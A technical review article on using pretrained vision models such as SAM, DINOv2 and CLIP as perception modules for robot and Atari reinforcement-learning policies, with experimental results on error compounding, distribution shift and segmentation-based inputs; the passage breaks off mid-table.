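# Foundation models as perception modules for robots and game-playing agents

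## How a pretrained vision model is connected to a policy

A robot that works from a camera and a program that plays a video game from the screen both have to turn images into actions repeatedly. Researchers long trained a single neural network to do this, so it learned both image processing and control from the same scarce robot recordings or game sessions. They can instead split the job by using a foundation model, a large network that is trained on broad data, usually images and text from the internet, and reused for many tasks. The pretrained vision model first processes the camera or screen image, and a separate controller uses its output to choose actions.

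Pretrained vision models are appealing partly because they can learn from existing internet photographs, while robot demonstrations take a long time to collect. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, reports that recording roughly 130,000 demonstrations for the robot model RT-1 took 17 months and 13 robots. Whether a model trained on photographs helps an agent act depends on what the model passes to the policy and what happens when its output is wrong.

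### The loop from image to action

The policy is the part of an agent that maps what the agent observes to an action. An observation is whatever arrives at one time step: one or more camera images, often the angles of the robot's joints, sometimes a written instruction. With a pretrained vision model in front, the mapping splits in two:

z = f(o),  a ~ π(· | z)

The perception module f maps the observation o to an output z. The policy π then draws the action a from a probability distribution that depends on z. The policy usually also receives joint angles and instructions, which do not pass through f.

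Most policies are trained by imitation learning or reinforcement learning (RL). In imitation learning, the policy copies recorded demonstrations, typically of a person steering the robot by remote control. In RL, it improves by trial and error from rewards. But a policy doesn't have to be learned. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot-arm system in which pretrained models describe the scene and a conventional planner searches for motions that reach the goal.

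A closed-loop system uses camera images of each action's results to choose the next action. An open-loop system takes no new images once it starts moving. TiPToP is an open-loop system that captures one pair of images from a wrist camera, plans the entire movement and then executes it. Shen and colleagues traced most of its failures to unstable grasps, which it cannot correct without new images. Many learned policies fall between open-loop and closed-loop control. They output a "chunk" of future actions and execute part of it, for as long as half a second to a second, before processing a new image.

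### The vision models, frozen and fine-tuned

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023 and trained on 11 million images, produces segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to an object. A user or another program indicates the object with points or a box. SAM spends most of its running time encoding the image, which is a drawback for a robot that needs new masks several times a second.

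Meta's DINOv2 is an encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers (features) for later parts of the system to use. Meta trained it on 142 million unlabeled images. Image patches that show corresponding parts of objects, such as the handles of two different mugs, tend to have similar features.

CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images to give each image and its caption similar vectors, so a program can score how well an image matches a phrase, even one that was never a training label. Many open-vocabulary detectors build on this matching to find objects named in free text.

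Vision-language models (VLMs), such as chat assistants that accept pictures, take images and text as input and produce text. A VLM trained further to output robot actions is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). In a VLA, the boundary between the vision model f and the policy π lies somewhere inside a single network.

Developers can leave the pretrained weights unchanged (frozen) or train them further on the agent's own task (fine-tuned). Freezing takes little compute and makes experiments easier to interpret, because robot training cannot alter the features. But it leaves the model's weaknesses on robot images uncorrected. Fine-tuning can correct them, but it can also erase useful abilities. He and Xu cite experiments in which training on actions overwrote a model's links between images and words until it could no longer describe the scene it was manipulating. A common compromise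 is to freeze the encoder and train a small adapter between it and the policy.

### Four kinds of output

The policy π cannot recover information that the encoder f discards. If two observations produce the same z, the policy has to treat them alike. This is useful when they differ only in the wallpaper, but a serious fault when they differ in the position of a knife. The four usual forms of z discard different information.

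The encoder can pass its features directly to the policy, either as one vector for the whole image or as a grid with one vector per patch. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared such formats using frozen encoders and one shared policy design. DINOv2's grid gave the policy 196 vectors per image, while the pooled version gave it one. Pooling saves computation but loses some detail about where objects are. The grid keeps that detail, but it also includes the tablecloth, the shadows and everything else in view, so the policy has to learn from its demonstrations what matters. The features also have no labels, so a person reading them can't tell whether the encoder detected a cup.

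A vision model can give the policy a mask or a masked image. A mask keeps the outline and position of selected objects but discards their colour and texture. A masked image blanks the background and leaves the selected objects' pixels unchanged. SAM-G, introduced in *Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning with Segment Anything Model* (Wang, Ze and colleagues, 2023), passes masked images to simulated robots. With either format, a person or a program must select the objects, and any obstacle left unselected is removed along with the background.

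A vision model can give the policy a list of named objects with their positions. In TiPToP, a VLM names the objects, draws a box around each and converts the instruction into a goal such as "crackers on tray". SAM-2, a successor to SAM, turns each box into a mask, and a depth model supplies the third dimension. The list suits a planner, and a person can check it when something goes wrong. With no robot training data, TiPToP matched or exceeded the success rate of a VLA fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations. However, the list is brittle because an object is either on it or absent. TiPToP also loses shape detail because by default it wraps each object in a convex hull, which exaggerates the size of a curved object such as a banana.

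A vision model can pass the policy a text description of the scene. Text can express relations and states that a bounding box cannot, such as a drawer being half open or a player having run out of keys, but it leaves out most measurements. "The cup is left of the plate" is enough to choose the next step of a plan, but not to close a gripper, which requires the distance in millimetres.

These forms can be combined, and the combination can affect whether the policy learns. Chapin and colleagues also tried SAM masks with a DINOv2 feature for each object, but withheld the objects' coordinates so that the policy received only appearance. The policy failed to learn the tasks. They attribute the failure to the missing positions, masks that flickered from frame to frame, and a pipeline too slow for closed-loop control.

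### Why a perception error costs more in a loop

In a closed loop, a perception error affects the next image, whereas in a photo-labelling test a wrong answer on one picture has no effect on the next. If the detector places the cup two centimetres too far left, the gripper moves too far left and may knock the cup over. The next image then shows a cup on its side, which may not appear in the training data, and the policy is more likely to err again.

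*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account of how errors compound in imitation learning. Suppose an imitating policy errs with probability ε in the situations its expert encountered. Over T steps on its own, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes in expectation, because each mistake can lead to situations the expert never visited. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, we would expect one mistake if errors didn't lead to further errors, but the bound allows 100, a mistake at every step. In DAgger, the paper's remedy, the learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for the situations the learner reached, and the learner is retrained on the enlarged data. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps.

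The T² figure is a worst case, and robots often do better. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined why imitation policies benefit from executing long chunks of actions without using new observations, which most earlier work had attributed to compounding errors. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, the best chunk length depended much less on measures that reduced compounding than on whether the demonstrator had relied on memory that the policy lacked.

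A vision model's score on still images can partly predict how well the system that uses it will behave. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz et al., 2023) tested this in simulation by putting 16 object detectors in turn into the same driving system, with the tracker, planner and controller unchanged. Average precision, the usual detection score, had a correlation of 0.81 with driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions. Better detectors generally led to better driving, but about a third of the variation in driving score remained unexplained, and the study used only one planner.

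Scores for planned movements can be less informative. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no significant correlation between closed-loop driving scores and the distance between a system's predicted path and the recorded one. However, they had only seven systems, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. A newer offline score that accounts for collisions and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop results over eight systems.

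### A detector that misses one frame in twenty

If a detector misses the target in 5% of frames, independently from frame to frame, then about 99.4% of 100-frame runs will contain at least one miss (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). A policy that abandons its grasp whenever the detector misses the target would therefore abandon it by mistake in nearly every run.

Three misses in a row are much rarer. The probability of missing any given three frames is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and a sequence of three misses could begin at any of 98 frames in a 100-frame run. Allowing for overlaps, about 1.2% of runs contain such a sequence. A policy that keeps using the target's last known position for two frames therefore completes almost 99 runs in 100 without losing the target.

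The policy needs that memory, but many policies lack it. Zeng and colleagues note that widely used imitation policies often receive only the latest one or two frames. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested how brief, independent losses of vision affect a real two-armed robot with frozen encoders. Each time the policy computed a new chunk of actions, they blanked all camera features with 10% probability. Successes over six tasks fell from 14 of 30 trials to 2 of 30. A second policy, trained with its dominant input removed some of the time, succeeded in 15 of 30 trials with or without the losses. Training, as well as an explicit memory, can therefore help a policy tolerate short gaps. With only five trials per task, the individual task results are noisy, and the experiment did not cover sustained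 loss of vision.

Sustained loss is the harder case, and the 1.2% figure does not hold for it, because whatever makes a detector fail on one frame, such as glare on a can or an awkward angle, is usually still there in the next. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) represents this with a two-state chain, in which the object is either detected or missed and has some chance of switching at each step. If misses still cover 5% of frames but last ten frames on average, only about 44% of 100-frame runs contain any miss, but about 37% contain three or more in a row, roughly thirty times the earlier figure. On a test set of still frames, this detector would score the same as one whose misses are independent from frame to frame.

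In the extreme case, the cause of a missed detection persists for the whole run. If the detector fails on transparent cups and one run in twenty involves such a cup, the policy has no last known position to use in those runs. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports an evaluation with 231 failed episodes, in which the perception failures often involved targets that the system never located.

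Piazzoni and colleagues tested how the duration of missed detections affects a simulated car following another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle in a larger share of frames helped avoid collisions only up to about 75%. The length of the longest gap between detections mattered far more. In the highway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), gaps of more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. When the lead car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and lost more time.

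Memory inside the perception module can close some of these gaps. *Object Permanence in Object Detection Leveraging Temporal Priors at Inference Time* (2022) gives an example in which a pedestrian is behind a street light for 30 frames. A single-frame detector loses the person, but a detector that carries information forward from earlier frames does not. The policy may also need to know how fast an object is moving. When Piazzoni and colleagues had a pedestrian walk into the road, even tracking losses of a single frame were dangerous if they were frequent, because the car could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake.

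Simulators can supply ground-truth perception, meaning the correct labels and positions read directly from the program. Because these labels never flicker, training on them can hide the problem of flickering detections until deployment. *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report (Team KuzHum)* (2024) describes a home robot trained this way. When a real model produced its object masks, they vanished between consecutive frames and the robot wandered unpredictably. The benchmark's developers measured the gap between ground-truth and real perception by replacing the true labels with those from a detector called Detic.

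### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent was trained in and those it is tested in. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) uses the notation o(s; E) for an observation that depends on the state s of the task (where the cup and the gripper are) and on viewing conditions E, such as camera position, lighting and clutter. An ideal vision model f would give the same output z for every E, but different outputs for states that require different actions.

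Five shifts recur in the experiments:

- **Background:** a new tablecloth, wall or room behind the same objects.
- **Lighting:** dimmer, brighter or coloured light. In the real-robot tests of *BridgeVLA++* (2026) the experimenters simply turned the lights off.
- **Viewpoint:** a camera in another place or at another angle. The LIBERO-Plus benchmark, as *OFlow* (2026) describes it, moves the camera nearer or farther, shifts it around the scene, and turns it on the spot.
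- **New objects:** targets of a shape or category absent from the robot's training data.
- **Distractors:** extra objects that have nothing to do with the task, sometimes chosen to resemble the target.

The notation doesn't describe new objects well, because they change the task as well as the image. For example, a different mug may need a different grasp, and recognizing the mug, even perfectly, does not provide that grasp.

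According to the summary of earlier benchmarks in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose robot policies are usually more sensitive to camera viewpoint and the starting positions of robot and objects than to lighting or background. Averaging results across different kinds of change can conceal opposite effects. Chapin and colleagues took a frozen DINOv2 and added a layer that gathers its patch features into ten groups, roughly one per object. In simulation, this raised the success rate from 27% to 48% under new textures and from 52% to 71% under new lighting. With distractor objects, the success rate fell from 39% to 21% because features of those objects were mixed into the groups that held the target or the gripper.

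### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To learn what a pretrained model added, an experimenter has to change only f and keep the policy design, the demonstrations or hours of practice, the tuning effort, the camera, the starting positions and the success criterion the same. He and Xu grade such comparisons on a five-level scale from E0 (a demonstration with no comparison) to E4. E3 requires that the conditions differ only in what is transferred and use the same training budget on the target task. E4 also requires the number of trials or training runs and a measure of spread. Of the 185 claims they graded, 145 reached at least E3 and only 15 reached E4. They chose the papers by hand, so the proportions describe only their collection.

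A result is much easier to interpret alongside two baselines. The first is a policy trained from scratch on the same data and tuned with equal care, because He and Xu cite studies in which such policies matched pretrained features. The second is the policy being evaluated, but with ground-truth perception, which estimates how much better it could do if f made no errors. If success stays low with ground-truth perception, a better vision model is unlikely to solve the problem.

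A comparison can apply the same rules to every model and still favour some of them. The SAM-based policy was not given coordinates, to match the other policies, but coordinates were what it most needed, so its failure is weak evidence against masks. Similarly, a simulator that pauses while the vision model f computes gives slow models an advantage they would not have on a physical robot.

Real-robot evaluations usually run fewer than 15 trials per task, according to Liao and colleagues. A policy that succeeds in 9 of 15 trials has a measured success rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 80%. A test of that size can distinguish two perception modules only if their success rates differ greatly.

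## Atari games seen through an image segmenter

Atari 2600 games are a standard test for reinforcement learning because a program can play them faster than real time and every game keeps a score. An agent usually receives the screen in greyscale, shrunk from 210 by 160 pixels to 84 by 84. It has to learn from the score alone which patches of grey are balls, enemies or walls. *Virtual Augmented Reality for Atari Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested whether SAM could do some of that work in advance.

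### Twelve games with and without SAM

The study added one preprocessing step before the usual two. SAM segmented each screen image, and the program recoloured it by segment. SAM-G keeps only chosen objects, but this program could not select objects, so background segments reached the agent too. The program then converted the recoloured image to greyscale as usual, so two segments in different colours could end up looking alike.

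The agents learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RL algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy. For each game, one agent trained on the SAM images and another on the raw screen, with the same settings. Each trained for 20,000 steps with a single random seed, the number that determines the random events in a run. The graphics card had 6 GB of memory, enough for only the smallest of SAM's three versions.

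Half of the twelve games usually show many objects at once, and the other half show few. The study left out games that rarely give rewards, since 20,000 steps would be too few to learn them.

| Game | Objects on screen | Score with SAM | Score with raw pixels | SAM score as share of raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | many | 505.1 | 390.3 | 129% |
| Seaquest | many | 230.4 | 218.1 | 106% |
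| Chopper Command | many | 932.2 | 889.6 | 105% |
| Space Invaders | many | 226.2 | 223.3 | 101% |
| Kung Fu Master | few | 73.2 | 78.4 | 93% |
| Q\*bert | few | 375.8 | 456.6 | 82% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | few | 505.5 | 704.9 | 72% |
| Frostbite | many | 114.6 | 183.1 | 63% |
| Breakout | few | 5.0 | 9.4 | 53% |
| Road Runner | few | 247.5 | 1,870.0 | 13% |
| Pong | few | −20.9 | −21.0 | no learning |
| Zaxxon | many | 31.4 | 2.9 | no learning |

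The agent using SAM scored higher than the raw-pixel agent in four games and lower in six. The study's text reports eight wins for raw pixels, but its table doesn't support that. In Pong and Zaxxon, the SAM agent scored slightly higher, though neither agent learned to play.

All four gains came in games with many objects. Five of the ten games with some learning have many objects, and four gains scattered at random would all land in those five only about 2% of the time, so the link with the number of objects may be real. But three of the four gains are between 1% and 6%, and a second seed could easily reverse them.

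### The cost of segmenting every frame

SAM took about 0.7 seconds per frame. Training lasted 15 to 19.5 hours per game with SAM and about a minute and a half without it. *Virtual Augmented Reality for Atari Reinforcement Learning* reports a slowdown of at least 500-fold, and the recorded times imply roughly 700-fold to 800-fold. At that pace, an ordinary Atari run of 10 million steps would take about a year on the same graphics card.

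The SAM agent and its raw-pixel counterpart trained for the same number of steps, which is the right comparison for asking whether SAM's output is easier to learn from. For someone who wants a good Beam Rider player within a day, equal training time matters more. In the 15.5 hours that the SAM agent needed, the raw-pixel agent could have taken about 14 million steps. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a raw-pixel PPO agent trained on Beam Rider for 10 million steps averaged 3,868 points, compared with the SAM agent's 505.

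### Whether small objects get lost

In the study, agents tended to score worse with SAM in games with few, small objects. The sample frames give no sign that the segmenter loses such objects, like the ball in Breakout. The segmented Breakout frame looked almost the same as the original apart from its colours, because Atari graphics already consist of flat patches. However, SAM added noise around the score counters and along the right edge, which the study suggests caused the lower score. Pong frames looked much the same, and in Chopper Command, SAM picked out even the small bullets.

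When SAM lost important objects, the cause was often not their size. In Road Runner, the game with the largest drop, the player's character almost vanished. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between floating platforms, SAM merged the whole playing area into one blue segment. It missed the relevant elements of Ms. Pac-Man entirely and picked up background instead of the characters in Q\*bert. Four of the six declines are therefore consistent with SAM losing important objects, whatever their size.

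The small-object explanation doesn't account for the gains, however. SAM also missed relevant objects in Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders, yet scores in those games rose. In Beam Rider, it segmented parts of the background instead. The evidence for and against the explanation is one sample frame per game, described in words. Nobody counted how often SAM gave the ball in Breakout its own segment, which would help test the explanation.

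The results also come from a single configuration of SAM. The study found that different settings gave "vastly different perception of the game scene", and it used fast settings that lowered segment quality. Slower settings might have recovered the missing invaders or the road runner. Another untried option was to blend the segments with the raw pixels, which would keep missed objects faintly visible.

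### What one short run can show

With one decision every four frames, 20,000 steps amount to about 22 minutes of play. Agents in the Atari literature commonly train for 200 million frames, about 2,500 times as long, so the experiment compares two agents very early in training. If the SAM agent leads at this stage, the raw-pixel agent could still catch up as it keeps learning its own features, but if the SAM agent trails because SAM has removed something the policy needs, the gap is more likely to last.

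Using a single seed adds a second uncertainty. When Luo and colleagues trained their raw-pixel agent on Breakout with three seeds, the mean score was 260 and the standard deviation 184. Those runs were much longer, but they give an idea of how much scores can vary between agents that differ only in seed. With that much variation, 226 points versus 223 in Space Invaders is not a meaningful difference, and even the halved score in Breakout could be due to chance. The Road Runner result is the most believable because the gap is more than sevenfold and the sample frame provides a reason for it. The slowdown was about the same in all twelve games, so a second seed isn't needed to confirm it.

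### A segmenter that learns from motion

SAM has no information about which parts of a game matter. An older system, MOREL, was designed to find them by assuming that important things move. Goel, Weng and Poupart trained its segmenter from scratch on each game, using 100,000 unlabeled frames of random play (*Unsupervised Video Object Segmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

The segmenter takes two consecutive frames and predicts 20 masks, a movement for each mask and a movement of the camera. Together these give the motion at every pixel:

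F(i, j) = Σₖ Mₖ(i, j) · tₖ + c

Here Mₖ(i, j) is the degree to which pixel (i, j) belongs to object k, tₖ is that object's movement, and c is the camera's movement. The program uses F to warp the second frame back into the first. Training reduces the difference between the warped frame and the real first frame, which the network can only do well by finding whatever moves. A penalty on the product of masks and movements keeps the masks small.

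In Beam Rider, decorative light beams move more than anything else on the screen. The segmenter learned to segment the beams and reached a low reconstruction error, but it missed the much smaller enemies, whose few pixels add little to that error regardless of how much they affect the score. In Space Invaders, the segmenter put many of the enemies into one mask because they march in formation. This is probably a problem only when the player has to aim at one of them.

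MOREL's agent could cope with such mistakes because it had a second image encoder, with no motion training, that could learn about anything the first one missed. Both encoders also kept learning during play. In Beam Rider, the agent did no worse than an ordinary one. Across 59 games, with 10 million steps per agent, adding MOREL to an RL algorithm called A2C clearly improved performance in 26 games and worsened it in 3. With PPO, it improved performance in 25 and worsened it in 9. The SAM agent had no separate input from the raw screen, and SAM's weights never changed. Oddly, Beam Rider was SAM's best game, though Goel and colleagues expected no benefit from MOREL there.

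### Segmenting once and learning from the labels

Luo and colleagues avoided most of SAM's computation with a system called INSIGHT. It runs FastSAM, a faster model for the same task, on about 10,000 frames of each game before policy learning begins. A tracking model follows each object from frame to frame, and FastSAM looks for new objects every tenth frame. A small network then learns to predict from the screen which objects are present, where they are and how large they are. During play only the small network runs, and a complete decision takes 2 milliseconds. The 10,000 frames come from an agent that has already trained for millions of steps, which INSIGHT's learning curves don't include.

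The small network keeps learning from the game's score during policy learning, and freezing it lowered performance in all five games of the main comparison. In Beam Rider, the average error over all objects was 5.5% of the screen's size with or without freezing. For the objects that the policy used, the error was 4.9% with the frozen network and 3.2% with the one that kept learning. Learning from the score improved accuracy on the relevant objects, which neither SAM's general training nor MOREL's motion rule could target.

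An agent that received only the predicted coordinates scored below the raw-pixel agent in six of nine games, including Beam Rider, where it scored 1,614 against 3,868. It scored higher in Breakout, Enduro and Freeway. INSIGHT instead explores with a neural policy that uses the network's internal features, and it matched or beat the raw-pixel agent in most of the nine games.

### Games with altered looks

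All the scores so far come from games that looked the same in training and testing. Later work changed the games after training and used objects read from the console's memory. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) worked out how the 128 bytes of Atari memory encode each object's position and built a tool that lists the objects at every step. Its output is close to ground truth, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 94% when checked against a separate method that finds objects by colour. Two neural networks that learn to find objects without labels scored 31% and 77%. On Tennis they scored only 4% and 40%, so tiny objects are difficult for learned detectors even if they don't explain SAM's scores.

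*HackAtari* (2024) added a way to alter the games, at first with 50 variations on 16 of them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) used both tools to compare inputs while keeping PPO and the length of training the same. One agent received the ordinary grey screen. Another received "object masks", in which everything outside the objects' bounding boxes is blank. A third received "binary masks", which also fill the boxes with plain white. A fourth received only a list of the objects' properties. Each agent trained with three seeds, only on the original game. The table gives the score before and after each change.

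| Change to the game | Raw pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: boxers recoloured | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball redder | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 49 → 47 |
| River Raid: new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
| Pong: opponent pauses | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 | 21 → −21 |
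| Freeway: cars stopped | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 30 → 0 |
| River Raid: straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 3,934 → 3,063 |

The first three rows change only colours, and there the object-based inputs helped a great deal. Binary masks did better than object masks in Boxing and Breakout because they contain no colour for the agent to depend on. One format gave each class of object a separate image layer. Its score in the maze game Amidar fell from 526 to 108 when the experimenters turned the enemies into pigs, probably because the pigs no longer appeared in the layer where the agent had learned to look for enemies. The raw-pixel agent's score barely changed, from 565 to 555.

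These results show what a policy can do when its perception still works after the game is changed. OCAtari almost guarantees this, since recolouring a boxer doesn't change his position. A segmenter such as SAM works from the image, so new colours could also change its masks. None of these experiments replaced OCAtari with a learned segmenter, so they don't show how much of the gain in Boxing or River Raid would remain with one.

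Agents given an object list were also much worse at ordinary play in some games, such as Breakout, where they scored 49 against 290 for pixel-based agents. Blüml and colleagues attribute this to the loss of spatial detail. Delfosse and colleagues had earlier found that list-based agents did at least as well as pixel-based ones in eight games, so the drop in score seems to depend on the game and on how the list is built.

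### Games with altered rules

In the last three rows of the table, the game behaves differently, and the advantage of using objects mostly disappears. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a road. Stopping all the cars makes the crossing trivial for a person, but every agent in the table failed completely or almost completely.

Pong is the exception. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can work out where the ball is from the paddle. That shortcut fails when the opponent stands still while the ball flies away from it. Agents with masks still won, while the agent with the object list lost every point. In a list, the opponent's vertical position is a single number, as easy to use as the ball's. Blüml and colleagues suggest that an image network processes neighbouring objects together, which favours the ball as it meets the agent's own paddle. A list of objects therefore doesn't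 prevent shortcuts by itself. Luo and colleagues also found that the decisions of one of their Pong policies were more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball.

In River Raid, the masks hurt performance when the river changed. The player flies a jet along a river and crashes on touching the bank, but the masks remove the banks as background. The agents using masks still scored as well as the raw-pixel agent on the original river, apparently by memorizing its course. On the changed river, they lost almost two thirds of their points, while the raw-pixel agent, which could still see the banks, lost about 15%.

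In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended HackAtari to more than 200 variations and checked whether the changes make the games harder for people. About 130 volunteers each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version. Scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, whose altered version had a new maze.

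The agents did far worse on the same 15 changes. Those that received objects again coped with new colours but failed after most rule changes. The best of them chose actions with decision trees over object properties and lost less than 30% of their score in nine games. IMPALA, which used raw pixels and a larger image network, also coped with some changes. It still beat the paused Pong opponent by 6 points and crossed Freeway's stopped traffic, but recolouring the boxers ruined its play as badly as any other agent's.

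In Kangaroo, the player climbs to rescue a young kangaroo and can earn points by punching monkeys. With the monkeys and their coconuts removed, the raw-pixel PPO agent's score dropped from 13,525 to 0. Blüml and colleagues explain that agents learn to prefer fighting monkeys over rescuing the young kangaroo. More accurate perception would not fix that, because the policy had never learned to head for the young kangaroo.

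## Masks from SAM in simulated robot tasks

The program that fed SAM's segments to Atari agents had no way to choose which segments to keep. SAM-G, which Wang and colleagues built for simulated robots, chooses them using one labelled image per task. The policy then receives only the robot and the objects needed for the task, on a blank background. To test whether masks help a policy work when the scene changes, Wang and colleagues train it in one unchanging scene, then test it on the same task with other colours or with a video playing behind the robot.

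### From one labelled image to a mask on every frame

SAM needs a prompt, such as a point on the object, and nobody can click on a walking robot in every frame. SAM-G finds the points automatically by searching each new frame for places that resemble the object in the labelled image. For a task with one object, it works like this:

1. A person supplies one image from the training scene, a mask of the object and three points on it.
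2. DINOv2 and SAM's own encoder each turn the image into a grid of features. From each grid, the program stores four vectors: one that summarizes the whole object and one for each marked point.
3. On a new frame, the program measures how closely the features at each location match each stored vector. This gives a 64 by 64 similarity map for each vector and encoder. The program averages the DINOv2 map with the SAM map, which leaves four maps.
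4. The best match on each map becomes a positive prompt, a point that SAM should include. The worst match on the whole-object map becomes a negative prompt, a point to leave out. The other three maps supply no negative prompts, because the place least like a walker's foot could be the walker's head.
5. SAM draws a mask from these five points. The program puts a box around the mask, adds the worst match inside the box as another negative prompt, and runs SAM's mask decoder again. It does this twice, so SAM draws three masks in all.
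6. The program blanks everything outside the final mask and passes the masked image to the policy.

SAM proposes three candidate masks each time, and SAM-G combines them as

M = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + (1 − w₁ − w₂)M₃

It fits the two weights to the labelled image in about ten seconds. Everything else in SAM stays frozen.

SAM-G leaves the RL agent unchanged and supplies it with masked images in both training and testing. Wang and colleagues added SAM-G to two agents, DrQ-v2 and PIE-G. DrQ-v2 learns its image encoder from scratch and has no special mechanism for handling altered scenes. PIE-G, from *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), uses a frozen encoder pretrained on photographs and was the best earlier method in the hardest tests.

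### Tests with new colours and moving backgrounds

The DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl) is a collection of simulated physics tasks, such as making a two-legged walker walk or swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. The maximum score is 1,000. Hansen and Wang turned it into a test of changed scenes, the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020). An agent trains in one fixed scene and then performs the same task, without further training, in four kinds of altered scene:

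- **Colour easy and colour hard** randomize the colours of the background, the floor and the robot itself, more strongly in the hard version.
- **Video easy** replaces only the sky with a natural video.
- **Video hard** replaces the entire background.

*Focus On What Matters* (2024) reports that Video hard removes the floor and the walker's shadow as well as the plain backdrop, and that the scores of all the earlier methods in its comparison fell sharply. A policy that had learned to judge the walker's height from the floor would lose that cue.

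None of the four settings moves the camera. Newer protocols are broader. *VIGOR* (2026), for example, uses seven kinds of distraction at two levels of difficulty, including changes to the camera's position. SAM-G's scores on the older benchmark don't measure how well it handles such changes.

### When masking helped

The table gives average scores over eight tasks. Wang and colleagues left out colour easy because every method found it too easy.

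| Change of scene | DrQ-v2 | PIE-G | DrQ-v2 with SAM-G | PIE-G with SAM-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour hard | 332 | 789 | 737 | 792 |
| Video easy | 365 | 723 | 818 | 793 |
| Video hard | 66 | 534 | 770 | 730 |

With a video filling the background, DrQ-v2 was almost useless until it was given SAM-G's masks, which raised its average score to 770, 44% above PIE-G's. In Hopper Stand, where a one-legged robot has to stay upright, DrQ-v2 scored 5 alone and 840 with SAM-G, while PIE-G scored 235.

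Masks helped less when colours changed. They more than doubled DrQ-v2's score but left it below PIE-G's, and adding them to PIE-G gained only three points. This is probably because a masked image keeps the robot's own pixels, so the policy's input still shows a recoloured walker in its new colours. That would also explain why DrQ-v2 with SAM-G scored higher on video hard than on colour hard, although Wang and colleagues rank video hard as the most difficult setting. Similarly, Atari agents performed better with recoloured boxers when the masks were filled with plain white than when they kept the colours.

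Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Small Models Coordination for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, also removed the original colours. They used SAM3, a later model that accepts text prompts, to find the robot and the target, painted each in a fixed colour on a black background, and trained policies by imitation learning. In a simulated cube-lifting task, policies with ordinary images and policies with repainted ones both succeeded 98.7% of the time in the training scene. With a recoloured cube, the success rate fell to 62.9% for ordinary images and 89.5% for repainted ones. With a recoloured tabletop, the rates were 18.4% and 90.7%.

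In the training scenes of two other tasks, closing a grill and lowering a toilet seat, images repainted in flat colours led to lower success than ordinary ones. Filling the target's outline with estimated depth instead of a single colour narrowed the gap, so the policy had apparently been using detail inside the outline. In a reaching task on a real robot arm, new appearances reduced success from 62% to 22–25% with ordinary images, but only from 88% to 82–83% with repainted ones. Ding and colleagues had fine-tuned SAM3 on masks from the training scenes where it needed help, so these figures don't describe the pretrained model alone.

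SAM-G's weak result with colours may also be specific to DMControl, where PIE-G already performed well and left little room for improvement. Wang and colleagues ran three further tasks with a simulated robotic hand: opening a door, hammering a nail and turning a pen. Under strong colour changes, PIE-G succeeded 64% of the time alone and 75% with SAM-G. In an easy video setting, the rates were 69% and 88%.

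### How much depends on the mask

To find out which parts of SAM-G mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the tests on four tasks. They also replaced SAM with Mask R-CNN, an older segmentation model trained on a fixed set of everyday object categories. These are the video-hard scores:

| Version of SAM-G | Walker Walk | Cartpole Swingup | Finger Spin | Ball in Cup | Average |
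|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 870 | 747 | 932 | 771 | 830 |
| No repeated refinement | 819 | 717 | 591 | 883 | 753 |
| No fitted mask weights | 803 | 336 | 919 | 802 | 715 |
| No hand-marked points | 805 | 491 | 688 | 847 | 708 |
| No DINOv2 | 782 | 307 | 862 | 404 | 589 |
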